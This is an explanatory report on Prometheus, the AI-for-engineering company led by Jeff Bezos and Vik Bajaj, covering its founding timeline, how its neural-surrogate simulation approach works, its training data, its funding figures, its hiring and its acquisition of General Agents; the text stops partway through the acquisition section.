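# Prometheus, the AI engineering company led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj

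## The company, its founders and how it became public

Prometheus is a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) tools for engineers who design and manufacture physical products, such as jet engines, computer chips and batteries. Its co-chief executives are Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Vik Bajaj, a physical chemist who helped start Google's life sciences division. The company has not released a product. 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, a Chinese-language report of November 20, found that the company's website had little more than a logo and that its tools were not open to the public, although Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, was already trying them privately.

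Bezos and Bajaj call their goal an "artificial general engineer". In a television interview on June 11, 2026, Bajaj described "a set of tools" with which engineers could get from an idea to a manufactured object much sooner (CNBC, *Transcript*, 2026). That is more modest than the name, which suggests a single machine that replaces a person.

Engineers today usually draw a new part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores the exact shape of each part and how the parts fit together. They then run a physics simulation, which divides the shape into many small cells and calculates the heat, stress or airflow in each, to find faults before making the part. Simulations are slow and leave things out, so engineers also build prototypes, test them and revise the design. Bajaj told CNBC that proving a jet engine design works usually takes years of prototypes, and that manufacturing the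 engine then involves many hundreds of thousands of processes. In Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, Bezos estimated that a manufacturer asked for the same engine with 10% more thrust might need a ten-year program. He wants to make this cycle at least ten times faster.

The founders distinguish this work from large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained mainly on text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bajaj argued on CNBC that nobody builds a bridge or a jet engine through words alone. The work involves shapes, assemblies and three-dimensional forces that change over time. Even so, Hoffman (2026) writes in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* that Prometheus aims to do for engineering and manufacturing what LLMs have done for text.

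### When the company began

Prometheus started in 2024 inside Foresite Labs, a San Francisco incubator that Bajaj led at the time and that mostly builds biotechnology companies. The Foresite Labs website gives 2024 as the year of incubation and names Arch Ventures, a venture capital firm, as its partner. Bezos's account is consistent with that date. He told CNBC that he joined "in late 24 with Vik as an investor", which made him a founding investor, and that work on the artificial general engineer had been under way since then.

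There is less outside evidence from the first year, and one report gives a different start date. WIRED's *Jeff Bezos’ New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup*, published in November 2025, said Bajaj began working with Bezos on the venture "earlier this year". Both dates may be right if Bezos did little more than invest at first. WIRED also found that Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, a former Nvidia research scientist, had joined early in 2025, according to LinkedIn. Delaware corporate filings show that Bajaj formed an entity that June to buy General Agents, a small AI startup, and list Foresite Labs' headquarters as the startup's new address. So the company was hiring and making acquisitions from the incubator's premises well before it was publicly known.

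Prometheus's leadership may have been less settled than the later interviews suggest. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes two researchers "once pitched to lead" Project Prometheus, as the company then called itself. They instead started their own company, Accelerated Understanding, and unveiled its first AI model in August 2026. Neither Bezos nor Bajaj mentioned an earlier choice of leaders when they told the company's story on CNBC.

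Many articles nonetheless give November 2025 as the founding date. The New York Times first reported the company's existence on November 17, 2025, citing three people familiar with it, but did not establish when the company began. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*, summarized the report the same day and listed the founding date and location among the details that were hard to find. SiliconANGLE's *Startup co-led by Jeff Bezos raises $6.2B* (2025) called both unclear, and nine days later WIRED still had neither. Later writers seem to have used the date of the news instead. Built In's *Inside Project Prometheus* says Bezos founded the company in November 2025, and Fortune (2026) repeated the date in mid-June, several days after Bezos had said "late 2024" on television.

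### The two chief executives

Bajaj studied biochemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, earned a doctorate in physical chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and did postdoctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Outlook Business' *Meet Vik Bajaj*. He became a research scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2011. Much of his research concerned magnetic resonance, the physics behind MRI scanners, and in 2013 he won the first Anatole Abragam Prize from the field's international society.

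He moved into industry in March 2013, when he co-founded Google Life Sciences and became its chief scientific officer. It was a division of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and was renamed Verily in 2015, which probably explains why some accounts say he founded it that year. At Google X he also worked with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin on other projects, including, according to Lichtenberg, the self-driving car that became Waymo. He left Verily in October 2016 for Grail, a cancer-screening company, where he was chief scientific officer until 2017. In October 2017 he joined the investment firm Foresite Capital, and he launched Foresite Labs a year later. In January 2023 he co-founded Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to discover drugs.

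Bajaj has worked more in medicine and biology than in engines or chips. His most directly relevant experience is in starting companies around new scientific methods. Prometheus has to rely on others for expertise in machinery, and Bajaj told CNBC that the staff includes people "who build things" and who teach the AI researchers which problems matter. Prometheus grew inside the incubator Foresite Labs for more than a year while Bajaj was the incubator's chief executive. He stepped down from that job in February 2026 to concentrate on Prometheus.

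Bezos knew Bajaj through investing in biotechnology companies that Bajaj had helped start or run, including Grail and Xaira, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to WIRED. Bezos had been Amazon's chief executive from its founding until July 2021, when he became executive chairman. He still owned Blue Origin but was not its chief executive, which is why Goldman (2025) could call Prometheus his first formal operating role since Amazon.

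Bezos said on CNBC that he came back because he was so impressed by what he saw as an investor that he "couldn't sit on the sidelines". He did not say when he went from investor to chief executive, but he had done so by the time of the Times report. He said he now spends most of his time on Prometheus and much of the rest on Blue Origin and AI at Amazon.

Bezos and Bajaj say they do not divide the company's work between them, although co-chief executives usually do. When CNBC's David Faber asked who does what, Bezos answered that they talk several times a day and are both involved in all the decisions. He called them both "jacks of all trades", which he thinks a company at this stage needs. Bajaj, who was sitting next to Bezos, agreed that the arrangement works. There is no independent account of how the two run the company day to day.

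### From leak to interviews

The company first described itself publicly with the slogan "AI for the physical economy", which appeared in reports on November 17, 2025, and could cover almost anything that is not software. The Times' sources described its focus somewhat more specifically as AI to support engineering and manufacturing in computers, aerospace and automobiles. Bajaj's LinkedIn profile identified him as co-founder and co-chief executive. In the days that followed, WIRED counted about three dozen other people who added the company to their profiles. Bajaj did not respond to WIRED's questions.

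Reporters and analysts guessed at what the company would do. Gandhi, in *Jeff Bezos enters AI race with Project Prometheus*, listed robotics among its aims, alongside engineering and scientific discovery. VKTR thought the company would likely emphasize adaptive robots for factories, and expected it to use world models, AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what an action will do. Built In wrote about automating manufacturing processes. GeekWire (2026) later explained that the robotics accounts were based partly on analysis of the LinkedIn profiles of the company's recruits, but a researcher's previous job is poor evidence of what a new employer wants from them.

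Bezos first corrected the record on May 20, 2026, apparently without planning to. He was at Blue Origin's site in Merritt Island, Florida, for another CNBC interview when the presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin described the startup as "really about AI robotics". Bezos interrupted to say "we have nothing to do with robotics." He said the company was developing an artificial general engineer and compared the product to "a very, very modern version" of CAD, but warned that he was oversimplifying. He said twice that it was premature to say much more.

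Three weeks later, on June 11, 2026, he and Bajaj gave joint interviews to CNBC, Axios and Semafor. Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn’t Worried About AI Taking Jobs* reports that Bezos also talked to The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times that week. The occasion was a funding round that valued the company at $41 billion. Axios noted, without giving a reason, that the company had by then dropped "Project" from its name. A California lawyer had applied to register "Project Prometheus" as a trademark for an AI company on the day of the Times report. That application may or may not have influenced the name change.

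Bezos told CNBC that the founders were talking because "the story is kind of leaking out" and people curious about so much money would fill a void "with nonsense". As examples, he cited claims that Prometheus was building robots and "doing world models". The founders also denied to Axios that the company was about automating factories, although Bezos acknowledged that customers could use its tools to design both factories and robots.

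The correction about robots is the clearest of these, and Bezos has repeated it. The denial about factories is narrow. Prometheus does not sell machines for the production line, but Bezos told CNBC that its software has to simulate manufacturing processes as well as the object itself, so the early reports correctly identified the industry but were wrong about the product. The rejection of world models may depend partly on how the term is defined. Researchers mostly use it for systems that predict what a robot will encounter or a camera will see next, and Prometheus is not building that. Under a loose definition, a model that predicts how heat and force act on a design would still count as a world model, and Bezos says such predictions are central to the work.

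The founders would not tell Axios how they train their models or when the first product would appear. On CNBC, Bezos promised only "early product rollouts", without giving a timetable. Hoffman said the lack of detail leaves Bezos open to critics who think he is using his name to draw in investors afraid of missing the AI boom.

Prometheus made its fullest public appearance so far on November 17, 2026, a year to the day after the Times report, when Bezos and Bajaj spoke for 32 minutes at Semafor's "Silicon Valley & The World" conference in Menlo Park, California. The slogan had become "AI for atoms". As 宇航猿 recounts, Bezos again ruled out humanoid robots, and also chatbots. He also gave the first specific claims about what the tools can design and how fast. The business was still described, as it had been in May, as software for people who engineer physical things.

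### Relations with Amazon and Blue Origin

Prometheus is legally a separate company. Axios reported in June 2026 that it has no corporate ties to Amazon or Blue Origin. Bezos's stated reason is that the idea "deserves a dedicated team that is obsessed with this one thing." In May, he had told CNBC that Prometheus was "its own big idea" and did not belong inside either company. When news of the company first broke, some writers assumed that it would be an arm of Bezos's other ventures, and Lichtenberg took its focus on aerospace as a sign that it would work closely with Blue Origin.

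Prometheus is separate from Blue Origin and Amazon, but it does business with them or may soon. Bezos called Blue Origin a "case study for a customer of Prometheus" and expects the tools to help it "immensely". He can also imagine Amazon as a customer, since he regards setting up data centers as a kind of manufacturing.

Prometheus needs large amounts of computing power and already buys some of it from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division and one of the biggest sellers. Bezos told CNBC it was "easy to imagine" Prometheus as an AWS customer and that any dealings would be at arm's length, meaning on the terms that two unrelated companies would agree. He added that the company gets its computing from many sources, because supply is so short that "you get it where you can". Bajaj then added, "Including AWS." According to Hoffman, Prometheus also runs a large cluster of its own graphics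 processors, the chips used to train most AI models, so it does not depend on Amazon alone.

It is harder to judge how separate the companies are in practice. Bezos is executive chairman of Amazon, owner of Blue Origin, and both an investor in Prometheus and its co-chief executive, so he has an interest on each side of any deal among them. An arm's-length price would protect Amazon's other shareholders and Prometheus's outside investors, but he and Bajaj gave no contract terms in the CNBC interview, so the assurance rests on their word.

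At the Semafor conference, while Elon Musk was combining his own companies, someone asked Bezos whether he would do the same with Prometheus, Amazon and Blue Origin. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Such A Funny Idea*, quotes his reply: "That’s such a funny idea. I don’t see that right now." Bezos added that he had nothing to announce. Tiarsmith read "right now" as a hint that he might not have ruled out a merger permanently, but two words of an unscripted answer are weak evidence for that.

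## How an AI engineer is meant to design physical products

A new jet engine begins as a list of requirements, such as thrust, fuel use, weight and noise. Engineers propose a shape that might meet them and revise it through repeated simulations and prototype tests. They also have to work out how to make the engine in quantity, which can force another redesign because the best-performing shape may be impossible to cast or weld reliably. Bezos called this cycle the "dream-build loop" when he spoke to Axios.

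The founders have given different figures for how much time they hope to save. Bezos told CNBC (2026) that a next-generation engine now takes a thousand people ten years or more, and asked what would happen if they could do it in five years, two or one. Bajaj answered "Absolutely" when asked whether one year was possible. Bezos gave Hoffman an example that was more ambitious about labor, in which ten engineers would do in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years. That would cut the time tenfold and the labor a hundredfold, from 1,000 engineer-years to 10. These are aspirations, and Bezos said "This is not a done deal". He expects change piece by piece, with very significant progress within about ten years.

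Faster design alone would not cut a ten-year engine program to one year. Suppose, for illustration, that such a program spends four years on design and simulation and six on prototypes, tests and preparing the factory. If a tool made design and simulation instantaneous, the program would still take six years. To reach one year, the tool would also have to predict manufacturing problems and the results of most prototype tests.

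Bezos seems to accept this, and told CNBC that also simulating the manufacturing processes is very difficult but possible. He listed stamping, forging, casting, 3D printing, milling, lithography and "hundreds of kinds of welding" among thousands of processes. When interviewer David Faber asked whether Prometheus could concentrate on a handful, Bezos said it could prioritize only to a degree, because a single complex object such as an iPhone depends on so many of them.

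The tools would not replace CAD. Bajaj said the CAD system is the "system of record", or authoritative description, for products like airplanes and jet engines. He wants to give engineers better ways to predict whether a design will work and to produce designs that are manufacturable from the start.

### Why the founders think text is not enough

On CNBC, Faber asked Bezos why a general LLM would not achieve the same thing, given how quickly LLMs are improving. Bezos replied that LLMs excel at knowledge work, including coding and mathematics, but that engineering operates at "a different level of detail". He said he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast, and that a model needs the right kind of data, which internet text does not provide.

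He extended the argument at the Semafor conference in November. According to 宇航猿, Bezos imagined putting six great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, in a room and telling them to build a small oven. They would probably have no idea how to start, and Maxwell's equations would not help them. Bajaj's example was the radio module in a phone, which requires decades of accumulated engineering practice and combined knowledge of heat, mechanics and electromagnetism.

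The gymnastics comparison is persuasive for a model that only reads and writes, but less so for an LLM that can operate engineering software. A gymnast improves by trying a move and falling. An LLM can similarly write instructions for a CAD program, run a physics simulation on the result, and use the calculated stresses to revise the shape. The coding tools Faber mentioned, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, already work this way on software, running a program and correcting it when it fails. The LLM does not have to know the physics in detail, because the simulation software calculates it. Bezos's answer on CNBC addressed what LLMs learn from, but not what they can operate.

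Prometheus has a good point about speed. A faulty program usually fails within seconds, whereas a detailed simulation can run for hours or days, and 宇航猿 writes that setting one up often takes days to weeks. An LLM that waits that long for each answer cannot explore many designs. A fast substitute for the simulation would solve the problem, and Prometheus is reportedly building one. But it would help any company's LLM that was connected to it. Prometheus's advantage would then depend on having better substitutes and better data than its competitors, and much less on the limits of text.

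The company's own product also appears to use language. 宇航猿 describes it as combining new CAD, physics simulation and engineering agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks), and reports a test in which an engineer gave the system a written prompt. General Agents, the startup that Bajaj's team bought in 2025, specialized in AI that operates a computer. If the product does use language, it is more like an LLM with engineering software than the gymnastics comparison implies. It is unclear whether Prometheus or another company made the part that processes the prompt.

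In November, Bajaj made a separate argument for specialization. He said that focus helps even among language models, and he attributed Anthropic's lead in coding to it. That is a reasonable point about company strategy, but the Anthropic models that do well at coding are general-purpose LLMs, so as a point about technology it could support the case against specialization.

### How a neural surrogate works

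According to 宇航猿, Prometheus has built its system on neural surrogates and a single multiphysics model. A neural surrogate is a neural network that learns from past simulations to predict the results of new ones. The report is a magazine article, not a technical description from the company, so the design details remain unconfirmed. Many other groups use the same general method.

The approach starts from a conventional solver, a program that runs physics simulations. For a turbine blade, an engineer enters the shape and conditions such as gas temperature and cooling air flow. The solver returns a field, which is a value for temperature or stress at every point in the blade. The calculation may take hours, and the solver starts from scratch for each new shape, even if it has already simulated many similar blades.

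Building and using a surrogate involves four steps:

1. Engineers generate many varied designs and run the solver on each, storing the shape, the conditions and the resulting field.
2. They train a neural network on these examples. If S(g, c) is the solver's field for geometry g under conditions c, training adjusts the network f until f(g, c) is close to S(g, c), usually by minimizing the average squared difference between them.
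3. They use the network to screen new candidates. Each prediction typically takes seconds or less, because the network does not solve the equations again.
4. They run the solver on the few best candidates to check the predictions, and can add those results to the training examples.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many designs the team needs to screen. In a hypothetical case, the team runs the solver on 5,000 designs at 10 hours each, using 50,000 computing hours. Ignoring the computing time for training the network, the surrogate saves nothing until the team has screened about 5,000 further designs, because the solver could have evaluated those directly in the same 50,000 hours. For 100,000 candidates, the solver alone would need a million hours, while the surrogate route would need the original 50,000, plus 500 to check the best 50 designs and a small amount for the predictions.

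With the surrogate, the team does the 50,000 hours of computation in advance, on many processors at once, so an engineer who later has a new requirement gets answers almost immediately. Any claim that an AI tool produced a design in hours therefore probably leaves out the computation used to prepare the tool.

The surrogate's main weakness is inaccuracy on unfamiliar designs. A network trained on blades with straight cooling channels may predict well for another straight channel but badly for a curved one, often with no sign of the error. Searching for the best design makes this worse. If the surrogate's temperature predictions are typically off by 20 degrees and the leading candidates really differ by 5, the top-ranked candidate is likely to be one whose temperature the network underestimated. The solver check in the fourth step is therefore important, and a reported speed means little unless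 the error is reported too.

Another difficulty is multiphysics, where several physical effects influence one another. Hot gas heats a turbine blade, the blade expands, the gap between the blade and its casing narrows, and the airflow changes, which alters the heating. Engineers often handle this by passing results back and forth between separate solvers. One model that predicts all the effects together could be much faster, but it has to be trained on simulations that include the interactions, which take the most computing power to run.

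The cost of the training runs also explains why Prometheus wants a general tool. A manufacturer that designs one new valve every few years would never screen enough candidate designs to justify 5,000 solver runs. If a model could apply what it learned about valves to pumps and nozzles, each new product might need far fewer runs, and Prometheus could spread the initial cost over many customers. How well such a model transfers between products is probably the most important technical fact about the company, and the founders have published no measurements of it.

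### Where the training data comes from

The companies that built LLMs could collect most of their training text from the web, but no equivalent collection of process settings exists for engines, valves or analog chips. Manufacturers own most of the existing data and have good reasons to keep it private. Bezos said in November that a company with truly distinctive data should not share it, according to 宇航猿.

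In many factories, nobody has recorded the data. Bezos gave the example of precision casting, where workers look for cracks in X-ray images or scans of a finished part, use their experience to decide where to add insulation to the mold, and try again. Many traditional plants lack even basic digital monitoring, so the knowledge stays with the people who do the job.

Bajaj told Hoffman that Prometheus creates most of its data itself and gets the rest from other sources where it can. The two founders said the data draws on established laws of physics and on test results from manufacturers they declined to name. Bezos added that some of it comes from working with companies that are improving their processes. In November Bajaj said the company's own multiphysics simulator generates synthetic data, which lets Prometheus train its basic models without a manufacturer's most sensitive process information.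 Creating data is expensive and is one reason the company has raised so much money.

Synthetic data leaves out whatever physics the simulator leaves out. If the simulator models metal as flawless, a network trained on its output will not predict a crack that starts at a flaw, no matter how large the training set is. Such omissions may hardly matter for an antenna, because electromagnetic simulations of simple devices agree closely with measurements, but they matter a great deal for casting and welding, where the result depends on impurities, worn equipment and the operator's technique.

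Bezos's oven story illustrates the same problem. If an engineer cannot learn how to build an oven from Maxwell's equations, data calculated from such equations cannot supply all the missing know-how either. An AI can learn more from many thousands of worked cases than from the equations alone, but the rest would have to come from real test results. The founders did not tell Hoffman how many test results they have or which products those results cover.

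Periodic Labs, a startup founded by researchers from leading AI companies, takes a different approach. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it uses AI-powered robots to synthesize compounds and plans to train models on the results. Each experiment may take longer than a simulation, but its measurements include effects that a simulator would omit. Periodic Labs is looking for new materials, such as superconductors that work at higher temperatures, so it competes with Prometheus only indirectly. 宇航猿 reports that Bezos has also invested his own money in Periodic Labs.

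How much the data protects Prometheus from competitors is unclear. When Faber asked about this on CNBC, Bezos said the need for such data made the company "very differentiated". When Hoffman asked the same day whether the data was proprietary, Bezos replied that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats", because the work is so difficult. The second answer may be more realistic for synthetic data, which any company with good solvers and enough compute can generate. Test results from manufacturers would be harder to copy, and Prometheus might also get them by buying industrial companies, which the founders have considered.

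宇航猿 names Neural Concept and P-1 AI as other companies working on AI for engineering and simulation. Large manufacturers may also compete with Prometheus. Faber said that Tesla already uses simulation to try to shorten its manufacturing process, and asked what would set Prometheus apart. Bajaj cited new approaches to AI for three-dimensional physics and a team that combines AI researchers with people who build things, but he did not give a result that a competitor had failed to match.

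### What the tools have reportedly designed

The only evidence Bezos gave in June was a claim about speed. He said that on certain internal benchmarks Prometheus could run "some of these simulations, much faster" than traditional techniques, but gave no figures for speed or accuracy. This is weak evidence because almost any neural surrogate is much faster than the solver it approximates.

Bezos made more specific claims in November. Tiarsmith reports him saying that Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work he said would take a team of 10 to 20 people months. 宇航猿 adds valves to the list and puts the usual time at six to nine months, or 60 to 180 person-months for a team that size. In calendar time, 12 hours is roughly 365 to 550 times faster, far beyond the tenfold improvement the founders want for the whole loop.

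It is unclear what the tools did in those 12 hours. Tiarsmith and 宇航猿 write that they completed designs. Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, writes that they completed simulations for designs, which would be a much smaller achievement, since a team spends much of six months deciding what to simulate. Faisal's article otherwise follows 宇航猿's closely, so the difference could just be loose wording. Neither article says whether anyone manufactured the chips, radios or valves, how they performed, or whether the figure for a human team came from a real project or an estimate.

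These products are sensible choices for an early demonstration. Analog chips handle continuously varying signals, such as sound or radio waves, and engineers still do much of the design by hand, adjusting one component at a time. Mature simulators already predict how these circuits behave well. An AI tool that can try thousands of variations overnight should therefore do well, and a large saving is plausible. A jet engine has far more parts, operates close to the limits of its materials and is much harder to simulate, so success with a chip or a valve is only weak evidence that the same tools can design an engine.

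宇航猿 also describes an internal test in which an engineer who had worked on the Mars helicopter at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one shaft. It chose the last, which closely resembled the real helicopter, and calculated details such as blade width for the thin Martian air. It also generated requirements and asked the engineer questions when the intention was unclear.

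Drawing up requirements and asking about ambiguities are useful abilities in an engineering tool. The match with the real helicopter is less impressive than it sounds, because NASA's Ingenuity first flew on Mars in 2021 and its design is documented in public photographs and technical papers. A model trained on any of that material could reach the same layout by recalling it. The engineer also knew the right answer and may have steered the system toward it when answering its questions. A harder test would be to have the system design an aircraft with no published design, such as one with a much heavier payload, and have independent engineers check the result. 宇航猿 mentions no such test, and no comparison with a general LLM given the same prompt.

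Blue Origin's private trials on two projects could provide better evidence, because a rocket company has experienced engineers and can test real hardware. The reports do not identify the projects or say whether Blue Origin built anything from the designs. Because Bezos owns Blue Origin, its trials are weaker evidence of demand than a trial by an unrelated manufacturer would be.

Prometheus could fairly easily arrange a convincing demonstration with a product as small as an analog chip. It could give the same unpublished specification to its tools and to a team of experienced engineers, have both designs manufactured, and ask an outside laboratory to measure the chips without telling it which was which.

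### From a design to a certified product

宇航猿 reports that an early Prometheus researcher, speaking anonymously to the media, questioned the goal, saying there was no such thing as one general engineer because engineering is so broad. A human engineer who designs turbine blades would not normally design a radio, which requires different equations, materials and rules of thumb. 宇航猿 also considers it much harder to get one underlying model to work across mechanical, thermal, electromagnetic and chemical engineering than to build a language model.

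Bajaj's description of the product as a set of tools partly answers this. A collection of specialized models behind one interface could be useful even if none of them were general. But it would lose some of the economic advantage of a general model, because Prometheus would have to pay for new training data in each field. Bezos argues for breadth on the grounds that complex products need many disciplines at once. That is true, but manufacturers now meet this need with teams of specialists, and an AI system might combine specialized models in the same way.

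The time and expense of checking designs in the physical world is a harder problem to solve. A chatbot's error may spoil a paragraph or create a software bug, but 宇航猿 notes that a comparable error in a physical design could burst a valve under pressure, ruin a whole batch of chips, or break up a rocket on the launch pad. Manufacturers will therefore want to test an AI tool's designs at least as thoroughly as their own, and probably more so at first. Even a chip designed in 12 hours usually takes months to manufacture before anyone can measure it.

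Aircraft and medical devices also need approval from regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires the maker of a new jet engine to show that the casing will contain a broken fan blade, normally by releasing a blade while a real engine is running at full speed. Better predictions could save a manufacturer a lot of time by helping it pass such a test at the first attempt, without a redesign. The test would still be required unless regulators accepted simulation in its place, and regulators would want years of evidence that the predictions were reliable. On CNBC, Bezos spoke approvingly of safety standards for bridges, aircraft and drugs, and said he saw no reason why similar rules would not eventually apply to tools built with AI.

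## Money, staff and acquisitions

Investors have paid or promised Prometheus between $14.5 billion and $18.2 billion, although it has nothing on sale. The range is wide because the company has not fully disclosed its funding, and the reported rounds do not add up to the reported total.

### The funding rounds

The early plans were much smaller. After a dinner in late 2024, Bajaj discussed an offer letter headed "Project Prometheus" with two AI researchers he hoped would lead the work. Reuters saw a copy, which listed more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing through the Series B, from investors including Bezos. (A company's Series A and Series B are its first and second large sales of shares to investors.)

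The New York Times reported on November 17, 2025, that the company had $6.2 billion in funding, roughly triple the earlier sum, with some of it from Bezos. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear who the other investors were. Axios later described the $6.2 billion as the Series A and Bezos as its largest backer, but did not say how much he had invested.

Reports of a much higher valuation followed in early 2026. A Financial Times headline in February called Prometheus a "$30bn start-up". VKTR then cited a Business Insider report that the company was valued at about $38 billion after raising a further $10 billion. *Prometheus funded like industrial buildout*, published by the investor-research site Sacra, dates that round to April and names JPMorgan and BlackRock as new investors.

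On June 11, 2026, Prometheus announced a $12 billion Series B at a $41 billion valuation. Axios named the investors as JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch Venture Partners and Bezos.

The April and June reports probably describe one round that grew. JPMorgan and BlackRock appear in both. In the June interview, transcribed in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), David Faber introduced the company as "raising its Series B round to $12 billion". The extra $2 billion in cash would by itself account for the rise in valuation from $38 billion in April to $40 billion in June, so investors need hardly have changed their opinion of the business. Sacra's *Project Prometheus* gives the total raised as $16.2 billion, which is the Series A plus the $10 billion reported in the spring. Adding June's $12 billion to that total would probably count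 most of the Series B twice.

### Why the figures conflict

Some reports, including Daily Tribune's *Bezos bets billions on engineering's next revolution*, put the company's valuation at $29 billion instead of $41 billion. The lower figure is probably the pre-money valuation, which excludes the $12 billion raised in the Series B round, and the higher figure is probably the post-money valuation, which includes it. New Space Economy, a commentary site, calls the $41 billion post-money, and subtracting the $12 billion gives exactly $29 billion. If so, the Series B investors together bought about 29% of the company (12 divided by 41).

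The two announced rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but 宇航猿 reports that Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion at the Semafor conference in November. Both figures can be right only if about $3.7 billion was counted in both rounds, which would leave about $8.3 billion of new money in the Series B.

Such an overlap is plausible. 宇航猿 writes that the $12 billion included some earlier funding arrangements, but does not give their size. Investors in the Series A may have promised money in stages and paid the later stages as part of the Series B, in which case both headline figures would include that money. The phrase "committed rounds" in the offer letter suggests that Bajaj was already thinking about commitments that covered several rounds. But Bezos may have been counting only cash received so far, with the rest of the $18.2 billion still to come. The question can't be settled without a breakdown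 from the company or its investors.

### What the money buys

Bezos told CNBC that computing is "a big chunk" of the spending and that creating training data is also very expensive. These costs overlap because Prometheus generates much of its data by running physics simulations. He said the company had enough compute for now but would need more. He told Hoffman that compute is "absolutely" in short supply and probably will be for some time, which is a reason to raise money and secure capacity early.

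Salaries probably account for little of the total. The offer letter proposed paying the two researchers a combined $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. Even if Prometheus paid its current staff of roughly 250 an average of $1 million each, which is surely too high, salaries would come to $250 million a year, or less than 2% of $14.5 billion. Computing could use up the rest much faster. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processors would cost $4 billion before electricity, assuming $40,000 for each processor, including installation.

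Bezos called Prometheus "a capital-intensive start-up" because it has to pay for data and computing before it has a product that could bring in revenue. How much money it needs also depends partly on its founders' choices. Periodic Labs, which also has to produce its own training data, raised $300 million in 2025, about a twentieth of Prometheus's Series A. Prometheus has a broader goal, but its founders also chose to pursue many kinds of product at once, and they have not explained how they arrived at $12 billion.

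When CNBC asked about further funding rounds, Bezos said the company was "not thinking about Series C quite yet". He also said it was too early to think about selling shares to the public.

### The criticism that Bezos's name raised the money

The timing of the early funding partly supports the criticism Hoffman mentioned, that investors were following Bezos's name. Bajaj's offer letter described more than $2 billion in commitments while he was still trying to recruit someone to be responsible for the company's scientific vision. So at least some investors seem to have been ready to back the people and the general idea before the company had a settled technical plan.

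At a technology conference in Turin in October 2025, Bezos said that AI was in an "industrial bubble" and that in such periods "everything gets funded", both good ideas and bad ones, as Lichtenberg reported. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, which invested in Prometheus in 2026, said at the same event that much of the capital going into AI would not deliver returns.

The founders have not answered the criticism directly. When Faber asked what progress justified so much capital, Bezos cited faster simulations in internal tests and the quality of the team. He also said the company had looked for investors who were interested in manufacturing and could help improve it. JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs fit that description only loosely. They are financial institutions with clients in every industry, although they could introduce Prometheus to many manufacturers.

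Bezos's best answer to critics may be that he invested his own money in both funding rounds. He would lose along with everyone else if Prometheus failed, so he is unlikely to be promoting something he doesn't believe in. But his belief is not much evidence that the technology works, and a loss that would matter to a pension fund might make little difference to him. The institutions may have seen confidential test results before they invested, which would give them better grounds for their decision than the public evidence suggests.

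### Staff and offices

PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents*, citing The New York Times, gives a staff of nearly 100 in November 2025. Bezos put it at about 150 in June 2026, and 宇航猿 at about 250 in November 2026. Gizmochina's *Backed by Jeff Bezos, Prometheus aims to build real-world industrial AI* (2026) reported "hundreds of employees" in April, which was too high if Bezos's figure two months later was right. On these numbers, the company added about 100 people in the five months after the Series B, twice as many as in the seven months before it. Bezos told CNBC that he had no target size.

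The company has teams in San Francisco, London and Zurich. In August 2026, according to 宇航猿, Prometheus leased about 9,300 square meters (100,000 square feet) of factory space at the former American Steel site in West Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco. It reportedly chose the building for its high-current industrial power supply. Prometheus may be planning to make and test parts there, which would give it physical measurements to check its simulations against. The power could also run computers, and 宇航猿 does not report what equipment the company will install.

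The AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Times, and 宇航猿 adds Microsoft. The best-known recruit is Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, who joined in early 2026 to run the computing infrastructure. At xAI he worked on Colossus, one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. 宇航猿 says he led its construction, while Gizmochina says he "helped build" it. Gizmochina's wording is safer because Kosic had left xAI by the end of June 2024, before Colossus began training models.

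Prometheus hired Kosic from OpenAI, where he had returned in 2024, although Gizmochina links his move to the departure of all 11 of xAI's co-founders. His role suggests that computing is a priority for Prometheus. According to 宇航猿, a large part of the company's funding is committed to computing, and Kosic has experience of building at that scale.

Other recruits are engineers from industry. 宇航猿 lists people from aerospace, chemicals, materials, marine engineering and energy, as well as from Waymo, the Red Bull Formula 1 team's advanced technology division and the part of Epic Games that makes its game engine. Game engine experience is relevant because the software has to calculate and display moving three-dimensional objects very quickly. 宇航猿 does not name these engineers or say how many there are, so the split between AI and engineering staff is unclear.

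Prometheus failed to hire the two researchers who received the offer letter, whom Bajaj had approached while looking for a chief scientist. They were Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who helped pioneer neural operators, a type of neural network suited to physics, and her husband, Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer. Reuters reports that they could have had 35% of the company between them, and that Anandkumar could have been its public face and a board member. They chose to continue with their own startup, Accelerated Understanding, which now also aims to use physics-based AI in chip design, making it a competitor of Prometheus.

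### The purchase of General Agents

The only company Prometheus is known to have bought is General Agents, founded by Sherjil Ozair, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and William Guss, who had worked at OpenAI. According to PYMNTS, General Agents started in 2024 and released its first product, a computer-operating agent called Ace, in April 2025.

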